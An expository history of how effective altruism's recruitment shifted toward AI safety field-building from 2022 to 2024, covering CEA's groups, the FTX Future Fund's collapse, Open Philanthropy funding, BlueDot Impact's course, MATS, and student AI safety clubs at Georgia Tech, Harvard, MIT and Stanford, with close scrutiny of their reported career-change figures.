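# Effective altruism community building and its turn to AI safety groups, 2022–2024

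## How effective altruism recruited people, and what changed in 2022 and 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Its early followers favoured cheap medical help in poor countries, such as insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. By 2022 many of them had turned to problems that could affect everyone's future, including pandemics, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (Deccan Herald, *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, November 2022).

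Longtermism and existential risk are the two ideas behind the shift to AI safety. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Anyone who accepts longtermism has a strong reason to work on existential risks, since extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Some researchers count AI among these risks because they expect AI systems to match or exceed people at most work, and doubt that anyone will know how to control them. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent loss of control and other serious harms from advanced AI.

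Effective altruism (EA) has always needed people as well as donations, and it put a good deal of money into community building, the paid or voluntary work of attracting people to EA and keeping them involved. Between 2022 and 2024, much of this effort moved to field-building for AI safety, which tries to draw people into that field and keep them there, whether or not they care about EA.

### The recruitment system in 2022

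The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran or supported much of the system. In 2022 it was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States that also housed 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In its review of that year, CEA said it did not want to control the movement. Volunteers or part-paid organisers ran the local groups, which were not CEA branches in the ordinary sense, and CEA offered them money, training and materials.

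CEA's *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023) counted 362 known active EA groups in January 2023, up from 233 in late 2020. Of the 309 active groups that answered CEA's census in December 2022, 150 were university groups. Most of the rest were city or national chapters, which mainly serve people who have left university. The number of university groups had roughly doubled in two years. CEA credited part of the growth to its University Groups Accelerator Program, which gave new student organisers a stipend and eight weeks of mentoring. In 2022, 208 organisers went through the programme, about ten times as many as the year before.

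CEA also ran conferences. It held its main one, EA Global, three times in 2022. There were also nine smaller regional conferences that year, called EAGx, whose local organisers chose the attendees. Total attendance at CEA's events quadrupled from 2021 to 2022. By then, CEA judged that the number of newcomers was already growing at or above a healthy rate, so it preferred to help people who had heard of EA get more involved rather than attract more newcomers.

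Nadia, an imagined student, is studying computer science in 2022. Her *first contact* with EA is through a friend or a stall at a freshers' fair. She signs up for the *introductory programme*, often called a fellowship, in which small groups read about and discuss EA ideas. The median EA group that ran one in 2022 had about 15 participants over the year. If her university had no group, she could join CEA's online version with about 2,500 others.

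If she likes it, she enters *membership*, which involves more reading and regular events, two or three a month in an average group. CEA counted somebody as an "engaged EA" after at least 100 hours with EA material and some significant action, and the median group reported six such members. A drop-out rate can't be calculated because the figures for engaged members and programme participants come from different sets of groups, but clearly fewer people reached this stage. Paid staff may have helped more people do so. Each of the thirteen groups with the most engaged members had paid organisers equivalent to at least one full-time post, though CEA noted that a thriving group may also find it easier to win funding.

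Nadia next applies to a *conference*, EA Global, and spends much of the weekend talking with people who already work on the problems she has read about. CEA's main measure for its events was the number of such connections, around 80,000 in 2022. She may then book an *advice call* with 80,000 Hours, whose advisers help people find careers in which they can do more good. The last stage is the *job*, or a grant that lets her train for one.

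CEA described an EA Global attendee who left software engineering to retrain for technical AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The attendee credited the decision to the support network at the conference. CEA picked the story to illustrate its success, so it shows that this path existed but gives little evidence of how often people completed it. It also leaves open the conference's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, since the engineer already had an intellectual interest in AI.

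Money came from a small number of funders. The largest steady one was Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2022 it took over CEA's role of funding full-time organisers at top universities. It also funded intermediaries, including a $4.9 million grant to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gives money to people and organisations that aim to grow or improve the EA community.

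### Why a path that began with EA often led to AI

Nadia's first discussion would probably have been about how to compare charities, or how much a person in a rich country can achieve by giving. Many of the people who funded it hoped she would eventually work on existential risk, particularly from AI.

Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) that her team funded EA groups and 80,000 Hours from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget. The team's goal was to increase the number of people motivated and well placed to work on longtermist projects such as reducing existential risk. In 2023, the web director of 80,000 Hours pointed out that the organisation's page on the world's problems ranked existential risks at the top, with AI first among them, but acknowledged that there was much less about this on the front page and at the start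 of the career guide.

Insiders disagreed about whether this amounted to concealment. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy convened a small working group on outreach, with members from CEA and 80,000 Hours. *Update on cause area focus working group* (Bastian Stern, 2023) reports that in the group's anonymous survey, six of eight respondents agreed that a significant fraction of EA outreach problematically understated how much it was motivated by concern about existential risk, and two disagreed. The answers were quick guesses from eight people, most of them senior, but the six who agreed were criticising a practice that their own organisations funded or ran.

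There was still a case for starting with a broad introduction to EA. Zabel thought that longtermist projects lacked suitable people who shared their aims more than they lacked money, and an introduction to EA helps identify such people. A student who attends weeks of discussion about how to choose between causes has shown an interest in doing good as well as in the technology. The student may also choose to work on animal welfare or global health, which many organisers considered a good result in its own right.

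Introducing AI safety through EA disadvantaged students who cared about machine learning but had no particular interest in charity. A commenter on Stern's post complained that AI safety had few places of its own for newcomers and was "hidden behind donating 10% and going vegan". EA-framed outreach presents EA ideas first and particular causes second, while cause-specific outreach presents one problem, such as AI risk, without asking people to accept EA. At the end of 2022, EA-framed outreach still dominated CEA's network, where only ten of the 309 active groups in its census were devoted to a single cause. CEA surveyed groups it knew through EA, so the census could easily have missed independent AI clubs.

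### What FTX paid for

In early 2022, EA had plenty of money, and its newest source was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance after the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, suggested over lunch that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away. Estimates of Bankman-Fried's wealth had at one point passed $22 billion (Fortune, 2022).

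The FTX Future Fund was the part of his giving that mattered most for recruitment. It opened in late February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. Within about four months it had made 262 grants and investments worth some $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). Effective altruism was the largest category by value, at $34 million. Biological risks received $30 million and artificial intelligence $20 million.

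The fund made grants quickly. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and invited them to recommend grants to projects they knew about. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. This suited community building, where a typical need is a few months' salary for one organiser. Entries in the database *ftx grants* for July 2022 include $52,000 to rent and furnish an EA office in Zurich for a year and $30,000 for six months' pay for someone supporting Harvard students interested in the long-term future.

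Larger grants funded the early stages of Nadia's path, or people younger than she was. The Atlas Fellowship received $5 million for scholarships and a summer programme for high school students, and Non-trivial Pursuits received $1 million to help students plan careers on pressing problems. Some of the money already funded study and research outside EA. ML Safety Scholars, which received up to $490,000, offered up to 100 students a nine-week course in machine learning and AI safety. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety.

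Deccan Herald reported that CEA's grant from the Future Fund was $13.9 million, the second largest on the fund's website. MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who both worked on the Future Fund, also sat on CEA's board of trustees.

The general mood influenced spending well beyond FTX's own grants. Zabel wrote that her team had come to value saving committed people's time above saving money. CEA likewise put growth ahead of cost at its conferences for most of 2022. *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) puts the cost of an EA Global in 2022 or 2023 at between $2 million and $3.6 million, or roughly $1,500 to $2,500 per person, excluding staff salaries and other overheads.

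### November 2022: the collapse and the cuts

FTX failed in the second week of November 2022, amid evidence that it had misused its customers' deposits. On 10 November the whole Future Fund team resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many it had already promised. An organiser who had turned down other work because of such a promise now had no salary.

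That same month, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist funding, though it honoured existing commitments and kept considering small or urgent requests. FTX grantees left without funding could apply if their work fell within its focus areas, but they had to compete with other applicants. It lifted the pause at the end of January 2023 and set a higher bar for grants. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* gave reasons besides FTX, including a fall in the price of Meta shares, on which Moskovitz's fortune partly depended, and growth in the community seeking grants.

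CEA first cut its spending on conferences. Before the collapse, it had funded applicants' travel to any EA conference that accepted them. Afterward, it told people to assume when making plans that it would refuse travel requests. It also expected to stop serving three meals a day and perhaps to cap attendance at some events. A travel grant could determine whether a student in London was able to attend a conference in San Francisco.

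Groups suffered less at first. In the weeks after the collapse, CEA saw no rise in the number of groups going inactive, though its census came too early to detect a slow decline. CEA expected fewer new groups in 2023. It also became more selective about which student organisers it would train, both because of money and because it worried about endorsing people who were not ready to run a group.

In January 2024 Effective Ventures, whose projects included CEA, announced in *EV updates* that its two charities had paid $26,786,503 to the FTX bankruptcy estate, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024).

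### AI progress and public attention

On 30 November 2022, twenty days after the Future Fund team resigned, the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. It released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. This faster progress led people who already worried about AI to shorten their timelines, meaning that they expected AI to match or exceed people at most work sooner than they had before. Nadia might need two years to get from her first discussion to an advice call, and longer to become a useful researcher. An organiser who expects decisive developments within five or ten years has good reason to look for a quicker route.

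Attention from outside the movement grew over the same months. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government held an international summit on AI safety that November. Students could now hear about AI risk on the news before attending their first meeting, so organisers had less need to introduce it through EA.

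Stern said that the fall of FTX, the progress in AI and the wider acceptance of AI risk had all prompted the debate over moving outreach away from the EA name. The movement towards AI-specific recruitment began earlier. Months before FTX failed, Zabel had listed AI safety courses and university groups among the things she might spend tens of millions of dollars more on, and Stern said that Open Philanthropy's rebalancing was under way before his working group met. One commenter, who had argued for separate AI safety institutions before the collapse, thought FTX was a minor influence compared with the growing interest in AI. That seems right for the direction of the change. The collapse had more effect on its timing, because it forced funders and organisers to reconsider what they were paying for just as recruiting for AI on its own became much easier.

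## Two training programmes with roots at universities: AI Safety Fundamentals and MATS

AI Safety Fundamentals and MATS both came out of university projects with close ties to EA and later outgrew them. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course that did not require participants to study EA first, began as AGI Safety Fundamentals in January 2021, nearly two years before FTX failed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A project at Stanford started MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced ones, in the winter of 2021–22.

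### A reading list for newcomers in Cambridge

In 2020, people in AI safety usually told newcomers to read the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. The forum had no reading order for newcomers, who could not easily tell an important post from a half-finished idea. Conversations took up researchers' time, and less confident people did not ask for them.

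In Cambridge, England, the only regular AI safety activity was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and stopped coming, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. In November 2020, Dewi Erwan, an organiser at EA Cambridge, talked about the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum.

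Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world took the first version between January and March 2021. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, each led five of them. EA Cambridge wanted group leaders so that they could run discussions in later rounds.

Erwan expected about 50 applications when the course opened to everyone that May, but more than 250 people applied. EA Cambridge accepted 168 of them, along with 28 facilitators. Pandemic lockdowns probably helped, since the course took place online. People in EA had also spent several years telling others that AI safety was a pressing problem while offering them little to do about it. The organisers advertised on mailing lists for AI safety and for EA groups, so many of these students probably came from EA's existing audience.

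Some people in the field doubted the need for the course because they had learned by working through the original papers and posts, and thought anyone serious could do the same. The organisers replied that even very able people waste time without a curriculum, and that the most able have plenty of other things they could be doing. Other sceptics feared that the course would interest more people in building AGI than in making it safe.

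### Why any group could run the course

By 2022 the standard version put four to six participants in a group with one facilitator. Each week they spent about two and a half hours on readings and exercises, then met for an hour and a half to discuss them. An optional opening week covered machine learning. Later weeks covered how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, how to train AI systems on human examples and judgements, how to break a hard task into parts that a person can check, and what governments might do. Participants could finish with a project of their own. Nadia could have encountered most of the field's main ideas this way in about two months without discussing how to compare charities.

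The organisers had modelled the format on EA's introductory fellowship, which many student groups already knew how to run. A good student could lead a discussion of a paper she had first read a few days earlier, because the readings supplied the expertise and a facilitator's guide supplied the questions. EA Cambridge's rough classification of its 28 facilitators in summer 2021 put 11 at an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, and only four at a machine learning PhD or professional experience. Facilitators who answered its survey had read, on average, about two-thirds of the core readings before the programme, and spent 2.6 hours a week on it outside the sessions.

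Each group also produced possible facilitators for the next one. If facilitators leave after one round, the programme stays the same size if one in five participants comes back as a facilitator, and doubles if two in five do.

Nine university groups ran their own versions of the course in spring 2022, including those at Georgia Tech, MIT, Harvard and Stanford. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was directing people to the technical and governance curricula, and to a version for groups that preferred to do all the reading during the meeting. BlueDot Impact, which had taken over the course by then, estimated in *Who we are* that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula, although it had not actively encouraged them to.

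Groups still copy the course and change it freely. The spring 2026 edition of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* lasts eight weeks, sets no work outside the meetings and begins with forecasts of AI progress. BlueDot Impact has published guidance for such groups, including a sample advertisement in which a college society tells students it is following BlueDot's curriculum. BlueDot also gives groups its discussion documents and access to almost all of its software.

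The weekly meeting gives people a reason to keep up with the reading. About 71% of participants in summer 2021 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, and BlueDot later put its average completion rate at about 75%, compared with roughly 20% for large open online courses. But quality varied considerably between groups, and a few of the 2021 groups dwindled to nothing. Participants have found it harder to keep up with projects, which they do largely by themselves. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session but only 50% completed a project, up from 36% in the previous round.

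### From EA Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and others who had run the earlier rounds founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. They had also been running a similar course on alternative proteins, and they said in their announcement that a new organisation would let them focus solely on the courses. The new name included neither EA nor Cambridge. The split came three months before FTX failed, so the collapse cannot explain it.

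The course was then close to the limit of what a few people could run by hand. For the 2022 round, two staff members spent two weeks assessing applications, and one spent a further three months on logistics. The organisers messaged acquaintances at the last minute to ask if they would facilitate, and often did not know who had attended a session or done the reading. BlueDot later automated most of this work, which cut the logistics of a course to about a fifth of one person's time. It also replaced many of its occasional facilitators with paid Teaching Fellows, who each lead five to ten groups and must first pass a mock discussion. The central course therefore became more professional than the campus copies, which still mostly depend on whoever is available.

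BlueDot grew quickly. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives 400 participants for its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. These counts are rough. When BlueDot set out its plans for 2024, it already claimed more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses, well above the 1,300 total for 2022 and 2023.

Open Philanthropy paid for much of this growth. It first gave support in June 2022 and recommended another $388,890 a year later, according to *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Good Ventures then lists a grant of $1,542,364. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* records about $4,977,548 over two years, and the next grant, also listed by Good Ventures, was $25,649,888 over three. These last four grants total about $32.6 million, a little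 under half of the $71 million BlueDot now says it has raised. BlueDot still got a large part of its money from EA's largest funder after leaving the EA group that started it.

In 2026 BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* describes how the organisation rethought its courses after more than 50 interviews with people in AI safety. Their preferred strategies ranged from government control over AI training to spreading AI widely while making society more resilient. Most students now start with a course called AGI Strategy, then specialise in technical AI safety, governance or biosecurity. Each course is free and takes 25 to 40 hours, much like the original, but students can now finish one in a week.

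BlueDot also does more for people after they finish than it did in 2022. It now offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and enter the field, and smaller grants for projects and events. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants so far.

### What the 37% figure counts

Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary source, reports that training programmes have achieved "37% career conversion". The figure comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which measured something rather different from career conversion.

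BlueDot's staff studied the 342 people they had offered places, out of 450 applicants. From the application forms, they estimated that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. About two years later they looked through each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and in January 2024 they sent former students a survey. They concluded that 123 people were working on AI safety roughly full time.

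That is 36% of 342, not 37%, and it includes the 18 who were in the field before the course began. Without them, 105 of 324 people (32%) entered the field. BlueDot deserves credit for including people who dropped out or never turned up in the denominator. The numerator is harder to judge because BlueDot did not give the survey's response rate or say which activities counted as AI safety work. An independent researcher on a small grant and an engineer on a company's safety team might both work on AI safety full time, but their positions are very different.

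Much of the uncertainty is about how many of the 105 would have entered the field anyway. In their applications, 85 said they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 expressed no interest in such a career. After comparing their original plans with their later actions and survey answers, BlueDot believed that "most of the 20" would not have been in AI safety without the course. In its conclusion, BlueDot rounded this up to all 20, which is still only 6% of the people who received an offer.

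An earlier survey, from 2021, also suggests the course mostly attracted people already leaning towards the field. At the end of the course, the 83 participants who answered put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at 68% on average. They estimated from memory that it had been 57.5% before the course.

The 20 could be too high or too low as a measure of the course's effect. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the course and the survey, and some of the 20 might have changed their plans because of those releases. But the figure leaves out the other 85, many of whom said the course helped them find work sooner or do it better. If the course saved someone a year of unguided reading, the field gained a year of that person's work.

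The cost per career change depends heavily on these distinctions. At roughly £440 for each of 342 students, the 2022 course cost about £150,000. That is around £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, but £7,500 for each of the 20 whose career change BlueDot attributed to the course. Longterm Wiki estimates $1,200 to $2,000 per career change, but it counts all 123 people, including 18 who had changed careers before they applied. It also gives the cost per student as $440 in one table, apparently with pounds mislabelled as dollars, and as $140 in another.

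BlueDot Impact now claims that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term on the page where it makes the claim. The fall from 37% to 25% does not show whether the courses have got worse, because the newer figure covers graduates instead of everyone with an offer, and counts roles found within six months instead of about two years.

A better test would compare students with applicants who were narrowly rejected. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes and found that none had done this, although they score their applicants and keep their contact details. Only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot's staff could run the same search of online profiles for the 108 applicants they turned down in 2022. If a similar share of those near the cut-off had entered AI safety, the course probably made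 little difference to whether people joined the field. The comparison would be imperfect, since some rejected applicants may have taken a later round or joined a local copy of the course, but it would be much more informative than asking students what they would have done without the course.

### MATS: a paid apprenticeship in research

Graduates of AI Safety Fundamentals knew the field's main ideas but had little practice doing research. MATS tried to provide that practice. It began as SERI MATS, under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Hubinger, who had taught one of the two pilot groups for the Cambridge course, was involved early on. The initials originally stood for a scholars' programme in machine learning and alignment theory, and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

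By late 2023, the programme no longer had Stanford in its name. That November, Open Philanthropy gave $732,631 to the charity AI Safety Support for its work on MATS with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants for MATS through AI Safety Support, totalling $2,381,609. Longterm Wiki now lists MATS as independent, with $23.6 million received from Open Philanthropy for general support.

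MATS gives its participants, once called scholars and now fellows, a research mentor, talks, workshops and introductions to other researchers. Its fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. Cohorts now have around 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's outcomes. The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. This kind of programme is much harder to copy than a reading list because it depends on experienced researchers giving up their time.

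MATS first reviewed applications centrally for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026. Before then, each stream (a line of research under a particular mentor or team) reviewed its own applicants, so a person's chances could depend heavily on which stream they chose. Central review should make it easier to hold applicants to one standard. It could also make it more practical to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since MATS would no longer have to combine the separate judgements of dozens of mentors.

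Competition for places at MATS is strong. Longterm Wiki reports 1,220 applicants for summer 2024 and an acceptance rate of 3–5%. That would mean 37 to 61 places, fewer than MATS had filled the winter before, so the true rate may have been somewhat higher. BlueDot, by contrast, offered places to 76% of its applicants in 2022.

MATS also pays people to take part. After feedback from alumni, it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the fifth cohort. A 40-hour week at the new rate pays $1,200, enough for many people to leave a job or turn down an internship. In that cohort, 48% were studying for a degree and 10% already had a PhD.

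MATS asked these scholars what they might have done that winter without the programme, and let them choose more than one answer. Independent alignment research without a mentor was chosen by 24%, and work at a technology company outside alignment by 21%. MATS mainly offered the first group better training in work they were prepared to do anyway. It might have brought new people into alignment from the second group, although someone with a job at a technology company could still have been planning to leave.

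### Where MATS alumni went

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 78% were working in alignment by MATS's published definition, which combined the 49% who were "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Control here means keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they do not share their developers' aims.

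The 78% is much higher than the job placement rate. Only about half of the respondents had a job or internship in the field, and the survey did not separate the two. Independent research can be serious work, but it can also be what people do while looking for a job. Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

People with good news are probably more likely to answer a survey from a programme that helped them. About 56 of the 72 respondents worked in alignment. If none of the roughly 85 alumni who did not reply worked in alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true share depends heavily on people the survey has no information about. BlueDot's figure for 2022 also comes to 36%, but its staff had looked up everyone they could find online, including people who ignored the survey. Comparing 37% with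 78% directly would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the programmes.

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents, mostly from recent cohorts (the sixth to the eighth). *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats their views of what MATS did for them as opinions rather than estimates of its effect.

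Other evidence suggests that some alumni have done well. Longterm Wiki lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among their employers, and credits alumni with founding the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Timaeus. It also says that 75% of scholars in a spring 2024 extension of the programme published their results. But many successes are to be expected from a programme that rejects most applicants, because it chooses people who were likely to succeed. Strong candidates whom MATS rejected may also have entered the field, but nobody has counted them.

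### The open course and the selective fellowship compared

BlueDot's courses have reached more than 10,000 people, while a MATS cohort takes about 120. Longterm Wiki estimates that MATS costs $20,000 to $40,000 per participant. It does not show how it reached this range, but the lower end is believable, since three months of full-time stipends at $30 an hour would come to about $15,600 before any other expenses. The 2022 AI Safety Fundamentals course cost roughly $600 per student at the exchange rate of the time, so a funder could have put between 30 and 70 people through it for the price of one MATS fellowship.

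That does not make the course a better use of money, because a MATS fellow gets months of supervised research, which 30 hours of reading and discussion cannot replace. MATS is valuable if a small number of people become much better researchers, and the course is valuable if a small share of its many participants take up the work at all. Funders should prefer the course if they believe the field lacks people who understand the problem, and the fellowship if they believe it has plenty of interested people but too few who can carry out a good project. Open Philanthropy has funded both programmes.

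BlueDot has started to offer something closer to a fellowship. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week, full-time programme in San Francisco from February 2027, with flights, housing and food included. Longterm Wiki identifies a shortage of programmes between introductory courses and selective research fellowships, which the new programme may help to ease. It will cost far more per person than the courses through which BlueDot grew.

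Neither programme requires applicants to accept EA, but both have benefited from EA's earlier recruiting. In 2021, EA Cambridge ran the course and EA mailing lists carried its advertisements. BlueDot then relied entirely on word of mouth until 2023. Even in March 2024, most participants came through referrals and paid advertising did poorly, according to Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. People tend to refer others like themselves, so the course could have kept drawing an EA audience for several rounds after the EA name had gone. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, admits that BlueDot had not collected good data on its marketing, so it is hard to say when the audience changed. The course has more than 10,000 alumni and AI risk is regularly in the news, so it has probably moved well beyond that first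 audience.

MATS depends on EA less directly. Its applicants need to know something about alignment, and in its early years they often learned this from EA groups, EA-funded courses or AI Safety Fundamentals. Student organisers who ran the Cambridge curriculum in 2022 encouraged their members to apply to MATS afterwards. A student could join a campus reading group that EA organisers had set up, then receive a MATS stipend that EA's largest funder helped pay, without ever calling herself an effective altruist.

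## AI safety clubs at Georgia Tech, MIT, Harvard and Stanford

In spring 2022, EA groups ran most of the campus versions of AGI Safety Fundamentals. That year, an organiser at Georgia Tech put the number of EA university groups at more than 80 but knew of only 16 student groups with significant AI safety activity, such as a reading group that followed the Cambridge curriculum. Most of the 16 had EA in their names. By November the organiser's tally had grown from 16 to about 30.

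The count of 80 was probably too low, since one person's tally can easily miss groups and 150 university groups answered CEA's census that December. The growth is still informative because it came before ChatGPT's release, when few students had heard of AI safety.

### Georgia Tech's first course

EA at Georgia Tech ran the course from February to April 2022, when the group was only six months old. About 30 of the 33 participants had no earlier contact with the group. Afterwards, about 15 participants planned to work on AI safety, including at least around a dozen of the newcomers.

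Most undergraduates have time to change such plans. Some participants also knew about AI safety before they applied, from online videos or from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, so not all 15 can be attributed to the course. Still, an EA group had filled a course with people who had never come to its meetings. Organisers at Oxford saw similar demand that term, with about 60 people in their version of the course. At Imperial College London, a weekly reading group drew 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and PhD students in computing.

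Georgia Tech's organisers advertised mainly through university mailing lists. They told students that the course covered current research in deep learning, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). They presented safety as the purpose of this research. Anyone who filled in a one-minute form got a free copy of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under human control.

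The Georgia Tech organiser advised other groups to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of their adverts to look more mainstream. The organiser also suggested using an AI safety name, because the average computer science student would assume that effective altruism had nothing to do with computers. However, the organiser didn't think the name mattered much overall.

Insiders complained that EA outreach understated how much its organisers worried about extinction, and the same complaint could be made about this advice. But students here learned of the worry much sooner. The course had AGI in its title, and participants spent some of the first weeks on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, so a student who found this absurd could leave after a meeting or two.

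### Separate clubs at Harvard and Stanford

According to The Harvard Crimson, Alexander Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, came across arguments about the dangers of AI when he began doing machine learning research. In spring 2022 he helped start the Harvard AI Safety Team, after a semester in which organisers had handed out *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and held reading groups and weekly dinners. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, Davies (2022) credited this outreach with much of the club's success, because it had given him interested people to invite.

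He emailed them one by one, and nearly all of them joined. They met for two hours over dinner on Monday evenings and spent about half the time reading in silence, so that everyone did the reading without having homework. Davies chose research papers and kept general talk about existential risk to a minimum. He wanted members to see alignment as an important problem and one of the most interesting they could work on. Juan Gil and an organisation called Worldline provided the funding.

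By the summer the club had more than 15 active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering careers in AI safety. This doesn't show much about how persuasive the club was, since Davies had admitted only people who were already considering such a career. He could be selective because the existential risk outreach had already persuaded people to consider one.

In spring 2022 the organisers of Stanford's EA group moved most of its AI activities into a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. Over the previous year they had invited more speakers on AI to the EA group's Monday dinners, and many students they had never met came. Some of these students had heard of the introductory EA programme but chosen not to apply. Some existing members complained that Stanford EA seemed to be only about AI. The split let the organisers recruit people who had no interest in EA, and let the EA group return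 to comparing causes.

Gabriel Mukobi, who led the new group, had come to AI by the older route, through effective altruism. He cared about animal welfare when he joined Stanford EA, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. In *The Tree of Life*, his plan for the group, he argued that people could work on alignment without an "EA mindset", and that many suitable students would dislike parts of EA. He still wanted to select for altruism and a sense of responsibility, because he worried about training people who would go on to make AI more powerful.

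Mukobi's emails to Stanford students that September mentioned neither EA nor longtermism, as Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) recounts. They warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. He left out the movement's name but kept its most alarming claim, roughly the reverse of what Georgia Tech's organiser recommended. Both approaches attracted students, and at Stanford 100 had completed the introductory and intermediate discussions by mid-2023.

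Mukobi's club was independent of Stanford EA but relied on the same funder, Open Philanthropy. The club's sponsor, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also offered student leaders at various universities a fellowship of up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

### A term at Harvard and MIT

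At the start of the autumn 2022 term, about 15 Harvard and MIT students read papers together in a single group. Three months later there were two large organisations, the Harvard club and its sister club, MIT AI Alignment. The organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that more than 230 people had applied for their introductory fellowship and about 130 had enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups.

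At Harvard that autumn, the organisers asked well-connected students in advanced mathematics and computer science classes to recommend the fellowship to their peers. They wrote different messages for different audiences and presented alignment mainly as a technical puzzle. Participants spent two hours a week for ten weeks reading and discussing the material with a facilitator. Nearly all the facilitators had done research on the topic, and many were PhD students. Most of the readings came from the Cambridge curriculum, but the organisers replaced those that groups meeting earlier in the week had found unhelpful. On other evenings, the club held social events in its office and question-and-answer sessions with visiting researchers.

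More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the clubs, and several spent most of their time on them. Two willing undergraduates at another campus could use the same readings but could not run the rest of the programme.

By the end of the term, about 60 of the 130 (46%) were still attending. BlueDot Impact reported an average completion rate of about 75% for its own courses, so the Harvard and MIT clubs lost unusually many people despite their better-qualified facilitators. Attrition was worse at MIT, and the organisers suspected several causes, including a later start, no office and fewer groups of friends joining together. They also found that many students liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. Two smaller fellowships on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants, though people who chose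 such a specialised subject were probably already committed.

In December 2022, Davies, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and one other organiser announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a non-profit to support the two clubs and other AI safety work around Boston. Jeyapragasan had previously run the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and Stanford's EA group. The organisation could employ full-time staff and rent offices, which would have been hard for students taking classes. Its first programmes included a winter machine learning bootcamp with a curriculum from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley.

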